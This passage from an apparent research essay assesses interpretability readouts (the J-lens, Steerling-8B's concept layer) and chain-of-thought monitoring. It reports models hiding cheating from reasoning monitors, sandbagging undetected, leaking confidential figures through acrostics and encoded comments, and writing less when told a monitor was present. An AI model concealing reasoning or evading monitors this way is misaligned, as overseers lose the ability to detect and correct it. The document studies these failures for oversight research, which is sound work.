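In both tests on deliberately trained models, the researchers knew what the training had planted and counted words that matched it. In the blackmail test, they chose which words to remove by looking at readouts from the same prompts they then used in the test. These are reasonable ways to find out whether a signal exists, but they don't measure how often an auditor would notice it among thousands of other words.

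In a blind test, auditors would receive a mixture of altered and unaltered models without knowing which were which or what kind of aim to look for. They would have to choose their method in advance and report false accusations as well as successes. A second group with the same amount of time but no lens would show how much the lens had helped. Marks and colleagues' original exercise was closer to this, since it tested whether teams with different kinds of access could discover the aim. METR's chain-of-thought monitor was also partly blind, because it had to detect the use of clues it had not been shown.

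Gurnee and colleagues gave the J-lens to an automated investigator, a copy of Opus 4.6 that could request readouts at any position in a transcript. It had to judge whether each of 18 claims about six transcripts was right, and another model scored its answers and evidence out of ten. On four of the transcripts, it did about as well with the J-lens as with a natural language autoencoder. However, the investigator already knew what to look for because it was given the claims.

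The J-lens did worse on the other two transcripts. One was the example in which Opus followed a reward for even numbers although the user wanted an odd one. The investigator had to establish, among other things, whether the model registered achieving a hidden goal. It found "reward", "contestant" and "rejection" in the J-lens readout and called the evidence inconclusive. Its average mark was 4.5 with the J-lens and 10 with the autoencoder. In the other transcript, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka alone at night, and the model answered in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions had suggested that the model took the user to be Russian even before the word "vodka". The J-lens showed nothing Russian that early, and it scored 6.0 against the autoencoder's 9.9. However, the comparison favours autoencoders because the correct answers came from earlier work with them. If the autoencoder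 had invented the early Russian identity, the J-lens would have lost marks for not showing it.

### How far auditors should rely on the J-lens

Nanda expects the J-lens to be moderately useful and wants to try it in audits of Google's Gemini models. He would run it early in an investigation to suggest explanations, and would treat a striking word in the readout as some evidence but not proof. He expects it to produce many false positives and miss important things, and would not be surprised if it failed to help in any particular case. He says basically no existing interpretability method is reliable enough to meet a higher standard. If the J-lens showed signs of evaluation awareness that a model hadn't mentioned, he would raise his estimate of the chance that the model was aware by "a moderate amount".

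Gurnee and colleagues recommend the J-lens for flagging transcripts for review. They decline to say that monitoring the J-space is sufficient or that every sophisticated plan must appear there.

These views fit the evidence. The audits support using the J-lens to look for leads, but they provide little support for using it to conclude that a model has no hidden problems, because nobody has measured how often it misses such problems.

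### What Steerling's tests measure

Steerling-8B is attractive to an auditor because its concepts already have names and their contributions to each word add up exactly. To explain a passage, its software adds each concept's contributions over all the tokens and ranks the totals. But none of Steerling's four interpretability metrics, its steering experiments or its human study tests whether this ranking would reveal a deception or a planted aim. Work on image bottlenecks has concentrated on accuracy, correction and leakage. This leaves no result from a built concept layer to compare with the J-lens audits, though someone may have tried to get one.

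In the human study by Madsen and colleagues, the machine-written name for a concept scored higher than a human-written one about 62% of the time. But people rated how well each name fitted a list of words taken from passages that the labelling software had tagged, not from Steerling's activations. The ratings are therefore stronger evidence for the dictionary than for the model's use of it. To assess the model itself, a language-model judge rated how well each concept's name matched the words its vector favoured, with an average score of 3.77 out of 5.

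Two of the other measurements are less useful for oversight than they look. Named and unnamed concepts together supply about 88% of the contributions to a word's score, counted by size regardless of sign, but this figure doesn't show how much comes from the named ones. The error in detecting named concepts is about 0.002, but this is an average over 33,732 labels, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. If ten labels applied to a passage, a model that ignored the text and gave every label the same small probability would have an error of about 0.0027. The low average is therefore weak evidence that Steerling would detect a particular rare and important concept.

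Successful steering shows that activating a concept changes the model's text. An auditor needs to know whether a hidden aim will activate that concept, which steering doesn't test.

Classification has a different limitation, because it tests whether a model can recognise something in its input. Suppose a model reads an inspection report and then writes "The bridge is safe". The sentence is honest if the report found no faults, but may be a lie if the report described serious cracks. Steerling could correctly detect "bridge engineering" and "structural safety" in both cases. A label for deception might not help, since the model would have learned it from passages about deception, which a convincing lie doesn't resemble.

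Steerling's concept activations may also be less informative while the model is reading a prompt, because its training checks the concepts only at the masked tokens it has to fill in. This could be a limitation in cases like the blackmail test, where the most revealing words appeared before Claude had written anything.

Research on leakage is probably the closest thing to a planted-aim test for built models. It repeatedly found models using information that their named concepts did not reveal. Those models had no aims and were not trying to hide anything, so the findings are discouraging for anyone who hopes that a concept layer will expose a model that is trying to hide something.

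### Words that nobody listed

A readout that uses a fixed list of concepts cannot show a danger that the designers left off the list. Steerling's list reflects the text it was built from. Science accounts for 38% of the concepts, and more than 3,700 concern mathematics, but only eight labels relate to alignment.

The J-lens draws on the model's whole vocabulary, so nobody has to decide in advance which words matter. Probably nobody would have put "panic" on a list of warning signs for invented software bugs. But the J-lens's entries are single tokens, while Steerling's labels can be up to six words long, so a builder could include "prompt injection" as one concept. Some single words are also too vague to help. Nanda suggests this may be one reason the investigator did poorly on the even-number transcript, since "reward" can mean many things.

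An automated monitor can lose the advantage of the larger vocabulary if it checks only for words chosen in advance. The evaluation-awareness detector checks for two words, and the test of the cheating model used a fixed set of words about deception. Such a monitor would miss "panic" even at the top of the readout. Nanda suggests giving a language model the top ten words from every position and layer and asking it what stands out. This monitor could catch words nobody had listed, but it would also have many more chances to mistake noise for a sinister pattern.

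## Whether readability lasts as models are trained, scaled and redesigned

Developers release new models every few months, so any method of reading them has to keep working as they change. Builders claim this as their main advantage, since a designer can put the same concept layer, with the same labels, into every new model. Nobody decides whether the next model will have a J-space or write out its reasoning informatively. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was less informative to a monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

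### Written reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

Only six months earlier, OpenAI had announced that *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. A model that can't shape its reasoning on request probably can't use it to mislead a monitor. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra has much more control over its reasoning. The testers used Yueh-Han and colleagues' method of giving models ordinary instructions about how to reason. When the reasoning ran to 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. One instruction was to think about anything except the question, which asked for the official known as the "masked man on the white horse". Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly.

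OpenAI also ran the monitorability tests of Guan and colleagues. A monitor that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the difference arose because Astra wrote less reasoning, and sometimes none. In several tests, the gap largely disappeared when OpenAI compared longer passages of reasoning of similar length. It remained in two tests, where a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Astra also used milder language about cheating. In a coding task where Sol wrote that it was bypassing a constraint, Astra tended to describe the same trick as ordinary modular code.

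A monitor that saw only the models' actions did better on Astra than on Sol. This is partly a real improvement, since Astra's final answers mentioned hints more often. But in one test, where both models leaked confidential figures, Astra scored better because it hid them badly, in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used acrostics and image metadata.

Shorter written reasoning matters most if the model can also do more without writing. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, with no written reasoning, Sol could solve half of competition maths problems that take a human 3.6 minutes, and Astra half of those that take 30.9 minutes, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. The institute also found that Astra's written reasoning was more compressed than Sol's and had more phrases with no clear meaning, though a reader could generally follow it.

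Korbak and colleagues' argument from necessity still seems to hold for longer reasoning. OpenAI gave Astra programming work along with a secret maths problem that needed 1,000 to 32,000 output tokens, and told it to hide the answer in its code. Astra could solve such problems, but a monitor that saw its reasoning and actions always noticed the maths. Deliberately failing a test takes much less reasoning. When OpenAI told Sol and Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection, a monitor reading their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's.

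The testers had asked for this deception, so it doesn't show that Astra would attempt it unprompted. Another result is closer to spontaneous evasion. OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy server, and a monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack. When the testers also told Astra that such a monitor was present, without asking it to evade the monitor, Astra wrote much less and the monitor missed some attacks. A monitor that also read Astra's actions still caught them all.

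### Better scores for Steerling

Madsen and colleagues report the opposite trend for their concept module. All four of their interpretability measures improved as they gave their models more compute, for both next-token and diffusion models. The larger models detected labelled concepts more accurately and kept the named and unnamed parts of the vector more separate. They also relied less on the residual, and their concept vectors matched the concepts' names better. In these experiments, stronger transformers did not learn to work around the module. The team also used the small models' results to predict the four values for Steerling-8B, and three of the predictions were close.

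However, Steerling's four measures have little in common with OpenAI's, which tested whether an observer could tell from a readout that a model had cheated or followed a hint. None of the four involves an observer predicting behaviour. Any model that understands text better should also find it easier to detect topics, so the topic-detection measure would probably improve with scale even if the model became harder to oversee.

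The measures also describe only the last step, from the final vector to a word. If the Guide Labs team doubled the number of layers beneath the module, the model could compute more before the final vector reaches the module, just as Astra can compute more before it writes a token. In the team's experiments, the transformer already made up a growing share of each larger model. A much larger Steerling could score better on all four measures while its written reasoning became less informative.

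A closer comparison would give a monitor the concept activations of several Steerling models and ask it to detect hints or cheating, as OpenAI's monitors do. But Steerling is far smaller than Astra, and nobody knows whether the trends continue to that size. The change from Sol to Astra does not isolate the effect of scale either, since the two models presumably differ in much besides size.

There is some evidence that readouts found inside ordinary models still work on newer ones. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored how strongly the internal readouts connected the model's behaviour to a suspicion that it was being tested. The readouts connected the suspicion to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts,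 compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. So Anthropic's tools, which may or may not include the J-lens, still give readings on newer models. But the rise could mean that newer models suspect tests more often, that their suspicions have become easier to read, or both.

### More computation before each token

Astra may also have a different architecture. Fortune (2026), following a report in The Information, wrote that it uses "recurrent depth", which means that the model can run some of its layers several times before it produces a token. Researchers call such a model a looped transformer. Wang and colleagues describe its depth as

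effective layers = L_fixed + T × L_loop

where L_loop is the number of layers that repeat, T is how many times they run and L_fixed is the number that run once. ByteDance's open model Ouro-2.6B has 48 layers and normally runs them all four times, so each token passes through 192. The repeated layers share their weights, which means that the extra depth adds computation without making the model larger.

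Looping increases opaque serial depth, the longest chain of operations between one readable point and the next. The 60-layer transformer from the earlier example had a depth of 4,920. Running all its layers four times would raise this to about 19,700. Sheffield and colleagues found no open chain-of-thought model with a depth above 17,000. The looped model would still have to write a token after its last loop. Some experimental latent-reasoning models remove this requirement by passing a vector, instead of a word, from one reasoning step to the next. A thousand such steps in the 60-layer model would allow a chain of nearly five million operations with no readable point in between.

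*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, looping has not made Astra very different in depth from ordinary transformers. A 32-layer model that loops twice is no deeper than an ordinary 64-layer model, and there is no obvious reason it should be harder to monitor. Raschka similarly notes that reusing layers does not by itself suppress written reasoning and that a larger ordinary model might also need to write less.

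A factor of two may still matter. The post cites an estimate that a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to double the length of problem it can solve without writing. At that rate, doubling the depth would make the length about six times greater:

2^(ln 2 / ln 1.3) ≈ 6.2

The estimate comes from experiments with several confounders, and repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones. But it agrees with what experts on circuit complexity told the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, which is that a limit on depth achieves much only if it is very low.

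Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, worries that developers could easily increase the number of loops in a looped model. Making an ordinary transformer deeper requires training a new model, while a looped one might need only a changed setting and perhaps a little more training. The research model Huginn was trained with an average of 32 loops and could use 64 afterwards. Later looped models have used fewer, with four in Ouro and two in Loopie, which is much larger at 20 billion parameters, so many loops may not be practical at scale. If they do prove practical, a developer under competitive pressure could make a model much more opaque very quickly.

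Wang and colleagues tested how the dial affects two small Ouro models. They included the correct answer with each question, presented as the user's guess, and a monitor judged whether the model's reasoning acknowledged using it. The table gives the 1.4-billion-parameter model's monitorability scores when they also told it in the prompt to conceal what had driven its answer.

| Subject | Four loops (the default) | Eight loops |
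|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

Neither worse performance on the questions nor changes in the length of the model's reasoning fully explained the decline. In some examples, the deeper version treated the user's guess as an independent check on its own answer, or didn't mention it. But scores barely changed in five other kinds of task, and the most striking result, on logic, rests on at most 50 questions. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that looped models were generally harder to monitor than ordinary ones of similar size or depth. The results suggest that extra depth can make it easier for a model to hide something on request, at least in small models, and that looping is just one way to add depth.

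OpenAI says it is quite confident that architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. That statement doesn't cover the ninefold increase in what Astra can solve without writing out its reasoning, although Pachocki also attributes the general decline in monitorability to causes other than architecture.

In a looped model, a built concept layer would still sit between the last loop and the output, but it would read the result of a longer computation. The J-lens's readings of Claude's early layers are already mostly noise, and looping could make early activations even harder to read, because each added loop would put more computation between them and the output.

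### Rewarding a readout for how it looks

Developers can also damage a readout by training on it. For example, if they penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. Training reinforces either behaviour only according to the reward it earns.

Suppose honest work passes a coding test half the time, cheating always passes, and a pass is worth one point. The developer subtracts one point for any mention of cheating. Honest work then scores 0.5 on average, and open cheating scores zero. Silent cheating scores p, the probability that the model can carry out the cheat without writing about it, so training favours silent cheating once p exceeds 0.5. The same penalty could therefore work on one model and backfire on its successor, simply because the successor can do more reasoning without writing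 it down.

In a small training run that was not part of any released model, Google saw a model increasingly leave its cheating out of its written reasoning, a problem Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had warned about in 2025. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from the safety card of Gemini 4 Argon. During the run, signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about cheating in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of cheating that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning cheating about as often as before.

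If the signs in the solutions track the true amount of cheating, then for every 100 cases of cheating at the start there were 126 at the end. Cases that the reasoning didn't reveal rose from about 11 to 46. Those it did reveal fell from 89 to 80, so someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a modest improvement.

The same thing can happen with readouts that aren't written in words. If a developer penalised Steerling for activating a named concept such as "fraud", the model could commit less fraud, or it could move the information into its unlabelled concepts or the residual. The small network that detects the concept could also become less sensitive. If a developer penalised "fake" in the J-space, Claude might come to represent the same judgement along directions that the lens doesn't read. Fitting a new lens afterwards would find some of these directions, but only ones that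 still made the model more likely to say "fake". Milder pressure could have a similar effect over time, for instance if a company repeatedly discarded training recipes whose readouts looked bad.

Avoiding direct pressure on a model's reasoning may not be enough to keep it readable. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant pressure of this kind on Astra, yet Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning. OpenAI has not found the cause, although the growth correlates with Astra's greater ability to work without writing out its reasoning.

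Pachocki's suggested remedies include monitoring activations and getting models to reason more verbosely, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Verbosity alone may not help much. When OpenAI prompted Astra to be easier to monitor on coding tasks, the monitor caught no more of its cheating, although prompting it to be harder to monitor did lower the catch rate. Training for longer reasoning could also lead the model to write text for the monitor that isn't needed for the task. This text would look informative but give the overseer little information.

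### Training what a model would say if asked

Anthropic has shown that training can also change a readout and the behaviour behind it together. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls the method counterfactual reflection training. It builds on the J-space, which is defined as directions tied to words the model is disposed to say. If Claude reasons with those directions, changing what it would say in a situation should also change how it thinks in that situation, even when nobody asks it to say anything.

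In contexts where certain ethical principles mattered, the researchers trained the model on what it should say if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. They did not reward honest actions or give examples of them. They then tested the model in the same contexts without interrupting it. Words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the J-space, and the model behaved better. To test whether the new concepts caused the improvement, the researchers removed them from the model's activations and repeated the tests.

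| Measure | Before training | After training | After training, with the implanted concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Deception | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

Removing the concepts undid about 83% of the improvement in dishonesty and 55% of the improvement in deception. This is good evidence that the model was using what the training had put into the J-space, but nearly half of the improvement in deception remains unexplained. Some of that may have come from changes outside the J-space, or the removal may have been incomplete, since J-lens vectors only approximate the directions the model uses.

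This is encouraging for overseers because it offers a way to improve a model's reasoning without penalising anything the readout shows. But it also means that developers can change the J-space unintentionally. They routinely train models to explain themselves, discuss ethics and describe their own character, and any of this might make "honest" appear in the readout in contexts where something else used to appear. In Anthropic's experiment the model's behaviour improved too, but a weaker or differently designed version of the training might add the words to the readout without improving the behaviour. A monitor that counted "honest" as a good sign would then be less reliable than before the training.

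Ordinary training changes what the J-space contains. Gurnee and colleagues compared a finished Claude model with the version that had only learned to predict text. After the later training, the J-space reflected the assistant's point of view, and safety concerns and sympathy for the user appeared while the model was still reading the user's message. When the finished model failed to suppress a thought it had been told not to have, the readout showed "damn". These reactions are useful to an auditor, but they come from training done for other purposes, and a later change to that training could weaken them or change what the same words mean.

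### What stays fixed in a designed layer

A designed layer protects an overseer from some of these changes. However much a company trains Steerling, the concept module stays between the transformer and the output matrix, with the same list of names and at most 32 named concepts active at a time. The contributions still add up to each word's score. An auditor's software will run unchanged on the new version, and nobody has to search for the channel again.

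The architecture does not prevent further training from changing what an activation means. A learned network computes each activation from the transformer's final vector, and training can change both the network and the vector. If a company trained the model to sell insurance and rewarded it for sales, without continuing to train it on concept labels, the activation of a concept named "financial reassurance" might gradually come to depend on how easily the customer could be persuaded. The exact sum would still include the concept's contribution under the same displayed name, but that name would no longer describe it.

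Continuing the concept loss throughout training would help, but it ties each activation only to the labels on the training text. Those labels are noisy, and they describe passages mostly written before the model had any aims. A J-lens fitted to the retrained model would at least take its labels from what the directions now lead the model to output. The builder's labels come from a dictionary made before training, so someone must recheck them after every substantial change to the model.
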